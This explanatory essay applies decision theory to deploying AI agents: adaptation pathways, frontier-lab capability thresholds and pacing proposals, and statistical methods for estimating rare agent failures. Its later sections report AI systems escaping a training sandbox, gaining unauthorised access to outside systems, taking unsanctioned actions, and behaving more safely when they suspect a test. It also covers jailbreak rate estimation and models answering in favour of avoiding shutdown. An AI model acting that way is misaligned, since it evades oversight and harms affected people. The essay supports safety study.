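Adaptation pathways help planners decide the order of these actions, on which adaptive policymaking gives little guidance. Planners use simulations or expert judgement to find each policy's adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting the objective. The date when this happens is the policy's "sell-by date", and it differs between scenarios. A rough estimate is enough, such as about 50 years from now, but no sooner than 40 and no later than 60. The planners then draw a diagram like a metro map. Each line is a policy, a terminal marks its tipping point, and transfer stations show which policies could replace it.

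The combined method has ten steps, from defining success to monitoring the results. Planners use it to decide what to do now, what to do now to keep later options open, and what they can postpone.

### A flood-defence example

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water behind a dam. In their scenarios, the sea rose by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the Dutch population fell from 16 million to 12 million or grew to 24 million. Success meant no floods, no harm to nature and a water shortage no more than about once in ten years.

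As the sea rises, the lake can no longer drain into it by gravity. The government could let the lake rise with the sea and build higher dikes, or keep the lake at its present level and install very large pumps. Only the higher lake would store more water for droughts, but nobody would need it before about 2080. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore suggested using water more efficiently for now, and restricting building around the lake so that the government could still raise the lake later. When sluices and dams needed maintenance, engineers could rebuild them to work at other water levels.

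The first estimate was that the existing policy would last about 30 years, but later model results suggested closer to 50. A government that had committed to major works based on the first estimate could have built them two decades early.

A replacement has to be ready before the old policy's sell-by date, so planners must also allow for the lead time, which is how long it takes to switch. If a policy is adequate until the signpost reaches a level *T*, the signpost rises by *g* a year and switching takes *L* years, the trigger should be at

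$$T - gL$$

Suppose that a dike is safe until the sea has risen 50 centimetres above its 2010 level, and that a stronger dike takes 20 years to plan and build. (The dike is invented, but the rates of sea-level rise come from the Dutch scenarios.) In the fastest scenario, the sea rises by about 0.94 centimetres a year and passes 50 centimetres around 2063. The trigger should therefore be about 31 centimetres, which the sea would reach in 2043. In the slowest scenario, the sea would not reach 31 centimetres until about 2090. The government can use the same trigger without predicting which scenario will happen. Because the trigger is set early enough for the fastest scenario, the new dike would be ready almost 30 years before it was needed in the slowest one.

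The plan would fail if the sea began rising faster after the trigger. If the rate doubled in 2043, the sea would pass 50 centimetres about ten years later, with the new dike only half finished. Long lead times are also a problem, because beyond a certain length an adaptive plan amounts to a decision to act now. The Dutch took about half a century to complete the defences they began after the flood of 1953, according to Climate Change Post. With a lead time of 50 years, the trigger would be at about 3 centimetres, and the government would have to start almost immediately.

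Planners also need a signpost in which they can detect change. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a real change in them is very hard to detect, while sea level and population change gradually and are easier to follow. A change in the rate of severe failures by an AI agent would also be hard to detect. The firm would do better to track something frequent, such as rejected requests, but then it has to assume that these become more common before a severe failure.

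There is little evidence on how well such plans work. The IJsselmeer study made many simplifying assumptions and relied largely on expert judgement because no suitable fast model of the delta existed. Haasnoot and colleagues also quote an earlier warning that nobody can prove a planning method's worth by watching one plan unless a competing plan runs in parallel.

### What keeping options open is worth

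Economists call the ability to change a decision later a real option, and Dutch planners have used real options analysis to compare ways of supplying fresh water. The server firm's table can illustrate such an option. Suppose the agent runs for two years, the scenario stays the same, and switching policies costs nothing. Suppose also that the firm knows which scenario it is in by the end of the first year and can then switch to the best policy for it. These are the two-year totals in millions of dollars.

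| Plan | SOUND | RARE TRIGGER | HIDDEN FAULT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BOUNDED for both years | 16 | 8 | −16 |
| FULL for both years | 20 | −80 | −200 |
| BOUNDED, then the best policy | 18 | 8 | −10 |
| FULL, then the best policy | 20 | −36 | −102 |

Starting with BOUNDED and then adapting dominates keeping BOUNDED for both years. With *p* and *q* again as the probabilities of RARE TRIGGER and HIDDEN FAULT, the option to adapt is worth

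$$2(1-p-q) + 6q$$

Being able to revise the choice is worth 2.00 million dollars under the optimistic engineer's guess and 1.96 million under the pessimistic one, so the engineers almost agree on its value even though they disagree about whether to choose FULL. Nearly all of that value comes from the chance to expand. The chance to retreat to APPROVAL is worth only 30,000 dollars on one guess and 60,000 on the other.

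The option matters most if choosing FULL would be permanent, for example because the firm would close its review team. In that case, 90*p* + 192*q* must be below 2 for FULL to be better than starting with BOUNDED and adapting. Without the option, 46*p* + 94*q* had to be below 2, so the faults now have to be about half as likely to justify FULL. Under the optimistic guess, the two-year advantage of FULL falls from $2.14 million to $140,000.

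A year's evidence will rarely be this good. Suppose instead that a faulty agent gives itself away during the first year with probability *d*, and that a sound one never causes a false alarm. After a year without a warning, the firm should move from BOUNDED to FULL only if

$$2(1-p-q) > (1-d)(44p+92q)$$

On the pessimistic engineer's view, the firm should stay at BOUNDED even after a year in which nothing went wrong, unless *d*, the chance that the year would expose a fault, was above about 29 per cent. The optimistic engineer would have chosen FULL from the start.

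The firm's starting policy also affects how it learns of a danger. Under BOUNDED, a reviewer may see a dangerous request before the agent carries it out, whereas under FULL the firm may only find out from the damage. In RARE TRIGGER, using FULL until something goes wrong saves 44 million dollars compared with keeping FULL for both years, but the firm still loses 36 million. If the first failure bankrupts the firm, it has no second year in which to switch. BOUNDED has the same weakness in the scenario where an action that looks reversible causes 100 billion dollars of damage, because this could happen on the first day. The only cautious ways to start would then be APPROVAL or not using the agent.

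A warning can also come too late to use. If the firm has dismissed its reviewers and needs six months to train new ones, three months' notice of a failure is of little help. Keeping a few trained reviewers on staff keeps a later response possible, as restricting building around the IJsselmeer does.

Waiting has a cost too, since a sound agent earns the firm less under BOUNDED or APPROVAL than under FULL. Waiting is worth the lost earnings only if the evidence could change the firm's choice or the cautious policy is better anyway.

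### Capability thresholds as adaptive plans

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have written plans of this kind. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes policies published up to 2025 by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and a model that reaches a set level of capability must have stronger safeguards. The test result is the signpost and the set level is the trigger. The policies also included commitments to halt work or withhold a model if the safeguards were not ready.

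Mengesha criticizes these triggers for operating inside each company and covering one type of hazard at a time. No policy clearly covers a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. The companies, cloud providers and governments involved don't know what the others would do in such cases, so they would have their most important conversations for the first time during the crisis. Other fields prepare for this. Countries have agreed to report certain disease outbreaks within fixed times, and nuclear operators share a scale for classifying accidents so that they don't have to argue about terms in an emergency.

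Mengesha therefore proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, and companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions set in their own plan arose.

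An advantage of the registry is that the parties only have to disclose what they would do in each scenario, without agreeing on how likely it is. A small version would need little more than some scenarios, a few willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. But nobody has yet shown that it works, and Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans that they could not or would not carry out. The panel could also leave out the scenario that actually occurs.

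The companies can also change their own triggers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and in November the organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement criticised the company for this. Adaptive planning includes reassessing a plan when its assumptions fail, so revising a trigger can be legitimate. One assumption behind a unilateral pause is that it makes the world safer even if competitors carry on, and a company could reasonably come to doubt this. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had already allowed for weakening its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them.

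A company has the strongest reason to revise a trigger just when following it is about to become expensive. Outsiders then cannot easily tell whether the company has learned something or wants to avoid the expense. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. A company could make its triggers more credible by fixing in advance what evidence would justify a change and letting an outside body veto it. The server firm has the same problem on a smaller scale if the manager who gains from FULL can also raise the limit on rejected requests.

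Companies sometimes act on warnings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from the isolated environment where it was being trained. The escape was a useful warning because it was serious enough to notice but not catastrophic.

### Waiting periods and limits on capability

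Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation to slow progress, including a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

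A waiting period gives people time to find faults before a new model helps to build its successor, even if no signpost has given a warning. Whether 14 or 90 days is enough depends on how quickly faults show up. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a research group, of how much waiting would delay the full automation of AI research. The 60-to-90-day rule would delay it by about two months if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. Anthropic's 14 days would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to them throughout. The forecast delay from postponing the training run was only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

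Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Much of their disagreement is about lead time. Developers can move in steps and watch for warnings if they need only months to make the next model safe, but if they need many years, they are in the same position as the government with the 50-year dike.

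*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes keeping options open without restricting the pace of AI development. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against hostile uses of AI. This might help a country survive a bad surprise, but it gives developers no extra time to find a fault before they build on it.

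In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of a fixed delay. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The signpost for the first limit would be whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin notes, the post does not give a trigger value for that limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

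One possible signpost is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text; a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new and transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, although he does not know what they will be. Perplexity is an attractive signpost under deep uncertainty because it might warn of dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

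However, companies divide text into units called tokens in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that this makes scores per token misleading. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 130, but one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 195. Their scores would be 1.0 and 0.67, and only the second model would appear to have crossed the limit. Regulators could correct for this by scoring models per character.

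Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), raises a more serious objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach it to write code and solve scientific problems. Perplexity measures only the first stage. Kaplan values it as a research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could keep improving their models without bringing them closer to the limit.

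An AI developer can change its behaviour to stay below a trigger while the danger grows in some other way. The Dutch planners did not have this problem, because measuring the sea does not change how fast it rises. Using several signposts would make such avoidance harder. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three other things to track: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company.

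## Can the rate of an unseen failure be estimated?

Supporters and critics of expected loss first disagree on a factual question, whether tests can show how often an AI agent will fail severely. If they can, the server firm can use that rate in its calculation and has little need for maximin or a large ensemble. Otherwise, any rate it uses is partly a guess. The simplest evidence is a series of tests with no failures.

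### What a clean record shows

Let *f* be the agent's failure rate per run. If the runs are independent and *f* never changes, the chance of *n* runs without a severe failure is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely, so statisticians reject every rate that would have produced the record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

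$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million. The firm would need 3 million clean runs to bring the limit down to one in a million. One failure in those 3 million runs would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million.

The 95 per cent describes how often this method gives a correct limit. It isn't the probability that this particular agent's rate is below 3/*n*. To calculate that, the firm needs a prior, which is a probability for each possible rate before testing. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability that *m* more runs will be clean after *n* clean ones is

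$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-f)^{n+m}\,df}{\int_0^1 (1-f)^{n}\,df} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When *m* equals *n*, this is just over one half. So after 10,000 clean runs, the firm should expect about an even chance of a failure in the next 10,000.

The uniform prior is an odd choice here, though, because it assigns a 99 per cent probability to the agent failing more than once in a hundred runs, and no firm would consider installing such an agent. If the firm instead treats each tenfold range of failure rates between one in a billion and one as equally likely, the chance that the next 10,000 runs are clean is about 94 per cent. The test record is the same in both cases, so the gap between 50 and 94 per cent comes entirely from what the firm assumed beforehand.

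A clean record is also evidence about whether the agent has a fault at all, but its strength depends on how rare the trigger is. Ten thousand clean runs cut the odds of RARE TRIGGER against SOUND by 63 per cent if the trigger comes up once in 10,000 runs, but by only 1 per cent if it comes up once in a million.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that limit, the software fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, so someone testing a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

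Repairing faults as they appear doesn't lower the failure rate enough. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. The last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

They found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the tests would take only 1.3 years. This didn't help with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second in normal operation. But a developer can run thousands of copies of an AI agent on simulated requests, and a server agent doesn't need the reliability of an aircraft. Their overall result is about extremely low failure rates, and a firm that would accept one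 failure in 100,000 runs needs far less testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, partly from the even-odds result. They found that adding other evidence, such as how carefully engineers had built the software, raised the reliability they could confirm, but not nearly enough for the most critical systems. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, even though it recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

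In 2016, Kalra and Paddock at RAND did the same arithmetic for driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless fleet was no deadlier would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same cars.

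Driverless fleets have since covered distances that no test programme could have afforded. Waymo, the largest American operator, had logged about 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025. Average human drivers would have been involved in one or two deaths over that distance, so even this was too short to estimate the rate of fatal crashes well. But injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and the distance was more than enough to estimate their rate.

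Waymo could collect this record only by putting cars on the road before anyone knew the rate. That was tolerable because a single crash harms few people. The firm can't learn the rate of a ruinous failure this way. Waymo also updated its software during that time, so its total combines the records of many versions.

### The case for estimating AI failures

The strongest argument that AI failure rates can be estimated starts from how language models produce text. A model chooses its words at random according to probabilities, so the same request might get a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. The model's developer can calculate those probabilities, so testers can measure how close the model came to failing even in a test it passed.

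*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) builds a forecasting method on this idea. Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated each test request's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the harmful output, and tracked how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added requests. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, then −log(−log *Q*(*n*)) rises in a nearly straight line with log *n*. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extended it to a large deployment.

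Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 requests produces a harmful answer once in 10<sup>6</sup> tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10<sup>4</sup>. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should then produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, even though a test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have produced none.

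Jones and colleagues tried the method on several Claude models, using 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Overall, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest.

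They also gave a Claude model up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, followed by multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, and by 14 points when no instructions in the small test had made the misaligned answer the likelier one, which is when a forecast is most needed. These are good results for failures that had not yet happened, though a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match how it acts when it runs a server.

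The method can also estimate the total risk from many requests that are each nearly safe. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

Other researchers have looked for ways to measure the risk of a single request with less computation. Ordinary sampling might need a million answers to measure a failure that occurs once in 100,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers and use its internal activity to sort the answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then make extra copies of the answers that seem riskier, drop some that seem safer, and adjust the weights so that each group still represents the same total probability.

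For example, if 10 of 1,000 half-finished answers look suspicious, that group has a weight of 0.01. The tester continues 500 copies of those answers, each with a weight of 0.00002. If 5 of them end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000. Finishing the original 1,000 answers would probably have produced no failures. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the tester sorts the answers. However, poor sorting makes the estimate erratic, and any one trial can still give zero.

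*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods that physicists use for rare events. The researchers steer a model towards unusual outputs and then correct for the steering. They demonstrated this by measuring how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read. They offer the work as a practical starting point, but this test is very different from measuring the behaviour of a large agent.

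*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides a rare failure into stages, so that a 1 in 100,000 event becomes five successive 1 in 10 events. This reduces the samples needed from about 10 million to 100,000. The paper applies the method to jailbreaks (requests designed to defeat a model's safeguards) in a population where at least one user in 1,000 was hostile. Its estimates differed from reference figures by 2.6 per cent on average, but the reference figures were uncertain by about 28 per cent, so the true accuracy is unclear. The method also needs examples of failures to judge which samples are getting close to one, and the server firm has no examples of its own.

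Someone also has to decide which estimates count as good. If the true rate is *f* and the estimate is *g*, one common score is

$$\ln\frac{g}{f} + \frac{f}{g} - 1$$

where a lower score is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Squared error goes the other way and penalises the high estimate 100 times as heavily as the low one. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the first score becomes infinite when an estimate is zero, which is a common result for very rare failures. They propose a family of scores that stay finite and let the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

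In a study that compared estimation methods on small models, the best method depended on how underestimates were weighted against overestimates. The study's own method usually did best when the two errors mattered about equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were much worse. A firm therefore has to know something about its losses before it can choose how to estimate its probabilities, although expected-loss calculations usually treat the two as separate inputs.

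### Where the estimates stop working

All of these methods require the tester to define the failure in advance. Jones and colleagues could check an answer for a particular phrase or keyword. It is harder to write a check that detects when an agent deletes something the firm wrongly thought was waste.

Even a serious failure can be hard to find in the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. A fourth case later emerged in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

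Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second figure is much lower mainly because the wider search included many transcripts where such a break-in was unlikely. In all four cases, a misconfigured test had connected the model to the open internet, so the rate under those conditions was probably higher than either figure.

A failure can be very rare overall but common in one setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security challenge with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Nine failures are enough to estimate the rate in that setting at roughly 11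 to 35 per cent. But the server firm can't apply that rate to its own agent, which does different work under different controls.

The 3/*n* limit and the forecasting method both assume that the test inputs resemble those in actual use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied larger numbers of requests but not different kinds, and that attackers may adapt and users may find new applications. Their largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the tests. They expect the line to continue beyond that, but nobody has checked whether it holds over billions of requests.

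The runs must also be independent. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) put the same questions to models many times and found that models with similar scores on an ordinary benchmark could have substantially different failure rates. Broadwater warns that if the answers are correlated, the calculated range for the failure rate will be too narrow. In the extreme case where 10,000 runs consist of 100 situations, each repeated 100 times with the same result, they provide only 100 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

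Models also change. If the firm runs 10,000 clean tests a month and the vendor replaces the model every month, the limit for each version can't fall below 300 in a million. Pooling a year's tests would give a limit of 25 in a million, but only if all twelve versions had the same failure rate. Tests of the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

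### When the model suspects a test

Unlike aircraft software, an AI model might behave better because it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

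A model that considers that it might be in a test may still act as it would have anyway. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, describes an experiment that gives some evidence of how much the idea changes behaviour. Researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models. Removing the idea that the situation was a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

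For newer models, the effect is less clear. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's reviewers linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the choices safer or more dangerous, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because nobody can correct the test results without such an estimate.

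Suppose, pessimistically, that a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs but never in real use, and that it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects one. Then only 400 of 10,000 clean runs are informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03 to 0.75 per cent. If the model suspected a test in every test run, the clean runs would provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use. Both cases are extreme. Testers can reduce the problem by using real tasks from the firm's own records, provided the model can't tell that they are replays.

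### Why more of the same data may not help

The 3/*n* limit falls as the firm runs more tests, but more testing may not solve the problem. Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that a larger sample can leave the same gap, as in Manski's example of the unanswered survey. The gap can be wide; in July 2025, about a third of the American households chosen for the government's main employment survey did not respond.

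Suppose that the outcome of interest lies between 0 and 1 and that a share *μ* of cases is missing. The overall average is

$$(1-\mu)\times\text{average of the observed cases} + \mu\times\text{average of the missing cases}$$

The second average could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall average could lie anywhere in a range of width *μ*, however many cases researchers observe.

The server firm's missing cases are the kinds of use that its tests don't represent. If these make up 1 per cent of the agent's work, and the firm has 10,000 clean runs covering the rest, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is about

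$$0.99 \times 0.03\% + 1\% \approx 1.03\%$$

A million clean runs of the same kind would only reduce this to just over 1 per cent, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 1 per cent of work that the firm has not tested.

Researchers often fill such gaps by assuming that data are "missing at random", meaning that the unseen cases resemble the seen ones. Here, this would mean that the agent fails no more often on strange requests than on ordinary ones, which is hard to believe if it might have a rare trigger. Dominitz and Manski recommend starting with the widest range and adding assumptions gradually, while keeping in mind that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. If the firm has good reason to think that the agent fails in at most 1 in 1,000 untested cases, the limit falls from 1.03 to about 0.03 per cent. The firm could instead collect a different kind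 of data, for example by testing the strange requests.

Some data will always be missing. Under APPROVAL, the firm sees every action the agent requests, but it doesn't see what would have happened if reviewers had approved the requests they refused, or what the agent would have done without a reviewer. Dominitz and Manski call such unobservable outcomes a fundamental source of missing data, which even a randomised trial doesn't remove.

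### Which failures have an estimable rate

This table sorts failures by whether testing can provide a rate.

| Failure | Estimable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to a known kind of request | Roughly | Testers can recognise it and sample answers repeatedly |
| Loss of live data during a routine job | Yes, or at least an upper limit | The firm can replay real jobs and count losses |
| Fault that an ordinary user sets off by accident | Often only an upper limit | About 3/*n*, while the model and its work stay the same |
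| Fault that an attacker searches for | No | The attacker's requests are not a random sample of past use |
| Harm that reviewers don't recognise | No | Nobody counts it |
| Misbehaviour only when the model suspects no test | No | The relevant runs are missing from every test |

Whether a failure's rate can be estimated can change over time. The rate of driverless injury crashes could be estimated once fleets had driven enough miles, and unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 could be counted, in one setting, after AISI saw them. A failure rate can also stop being estimable when a vendor releases a new model.

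If customers occasionally send the dangerous input in RARE TRIGGER by accident, a large enough sample of real requests will let the firm put an upper bound on how often this happens, but past requests are a poor guide if an attacker is looking for the input. Sampling is mostly unhelpful for HIDDEN FAULT, because the agent does harm through actions that the firm considers reversible and may not examine. The firm could therefore replace its engineers' views about accidental triggers with a measured bound, but its probability for HIDDEN FAULT would still rest largely on expert judgement.

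## Do rankings without probabilities contain hidden ones?

Supporters of RDM prefer not to base the firm's choice on a guess about HIDDEN FAULT. They instead compare policies by how wide a range of scenarios or probability assignments each one handles acceptably. That comparison requires a way to measure the ranges, and Mogensen and Thorstad worry that the measure is effectively a probability.

### Counting scenarios

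Suppose a policy passes in a scenario if its regret there is at most $1 million. In the firm's regret table, FULL passes only in SOUND, BOUNDED only in RARE TRIGGER and APPROVAL only in HIDDEN FAULT, so all three tie. The firm can break the tie by splitting any scenario into two variants with the same results, such as SOUND with and without traffic growth.

| Scenarios in which each policy passes | APPROVAL | BOUNDED | FULL |
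|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SOUND divided in two | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| RARE TRIGGER divided in two | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| HIDDEN FAULT divided in two | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The firm can make any policy win by changing how it divides the columns, without learning anything about the agent. Counting passes gives every column the same weight, so splitting SOUND into two columns raises its total weight from a third to a half. In effect, the firm treats the columns as equally likely, scores each policy 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

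In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta gave an early definition of robustness in operations research. They defined the robustness of a first decision as the share of all acceptable long-run plans that it leaves possible. If the server firm can think of five acceptable ways to run its servers in three years' time, and dismissing its reviewers would leave only one of them possible, that decision has a robustness of one fifth. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Rosenhead and colleagues themselves said their measure was equivalent to giving every outcome the same probability and scoring it 1 or 0.

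Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule ignore how many times a column appears, so they satisfy an axiom that TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call "column duplication", which says that adding a copy of an existing column should not change the choice. But splitting a column can change the choice if the split reveals new detail. For example, APPROVAL's result of −2 million in HIDDEN FAULT might be an average. Perhaps reviewers catch the fault four times in five, which leaves the firm with 1 million, and otherwise the firm loses 14 million. Suppose BOUNDED loses 8 million and FULL loses 100 million whether or not reviewers catch the fault.

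If the firm gives the two cases separate columns, APPROVAL's worst result becomes −14, and the maximin choice switches from APPROVAL to BOUNDED. The minimax regret choice switches from BOUNDED to APPROVAL, because BOUNDED now has a regret of 9 in the column where reviewers would have caught the fault, while APPROVAL's largest regret is still 8.

Expected loss gives the same answer after either kind of division, provided the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole. This is an advantage of using probabilities, though the firm needs a source for them.

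### Counting probability assignments

Lempert and colleagues also mention a version of their method in which analysts test policies over many probability assignments instead of many scenarios. A policy passes under an assignment if its expected result is good enough.

Mogensen and Thorstad explain the appeal of this version by imagining a committee in which each member holds one of the probability assignments that the evidence allows. Maxmin expected utility scores each policy by the assessment of the member most pessimistic about it. Under a more permissive rule, a policy is acceptable if it is best according to at least one member, so both BOUNDED and FULL would be acceptable if the committee consisted of the firm's two engineers. Hurwicz's rule, applied to the committee, again uses only the most optimistic and most pessimistic members' assessments of each policy.

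Ignoring most of the committee seems wrong, but "most" only makes sense if we can compare the sizes of groups of members. A set of probabilities usually has infinitely many members, so we can't do this just by counting.

Martin Starr's domain criterion (1966), which Lempert has cited as an inspiration for robust satisficing, does this explicitly. It gives equal weight to every possible probability assignment and selects the policy that is best on the largest share of them. Starr thought this safer than relying on a single assignment. With the firm's payoffs, BOUNDED is best on 66.6 per cent of assignments, APPROVAL on 33.3 per cent and FULL on 0.1 per cent, so the criterion selects BOUNDED. But if the firm divides HIDDEN FAULT into two identical columns, APPROVAL becomes best on 61 per cent and is selected instead. The result of counting assignments therefore depends on how the firm divides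 the scenarios, as does the result of counting scenarios.

Starr described each share as the probability that an assignment drawn at random would favour the policy. Savage objected to second-order probabilities like these, meaning probabilities about which probability assignment is correct. If μ<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that assignment π<sub>*i*</sub> is the correct one, then the probability of scenario *s* is simply

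$$\Pr(s)=\sum_i \mu_i\,\pi_i(s)$$

If the firm thinks each engineer is equally likely to be right, its own probability for RARE TRIGGER is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.5%. This calculation assumes that anyone who learned which probability assignment the evidence supported would adopt it. Mogensen and Thorstad find this principle very plausible, though it has critics. Starr's equal weights give each of the firm's three scenarios a probability of one third, including hidden faults, which the firm had said it could not put a number on.

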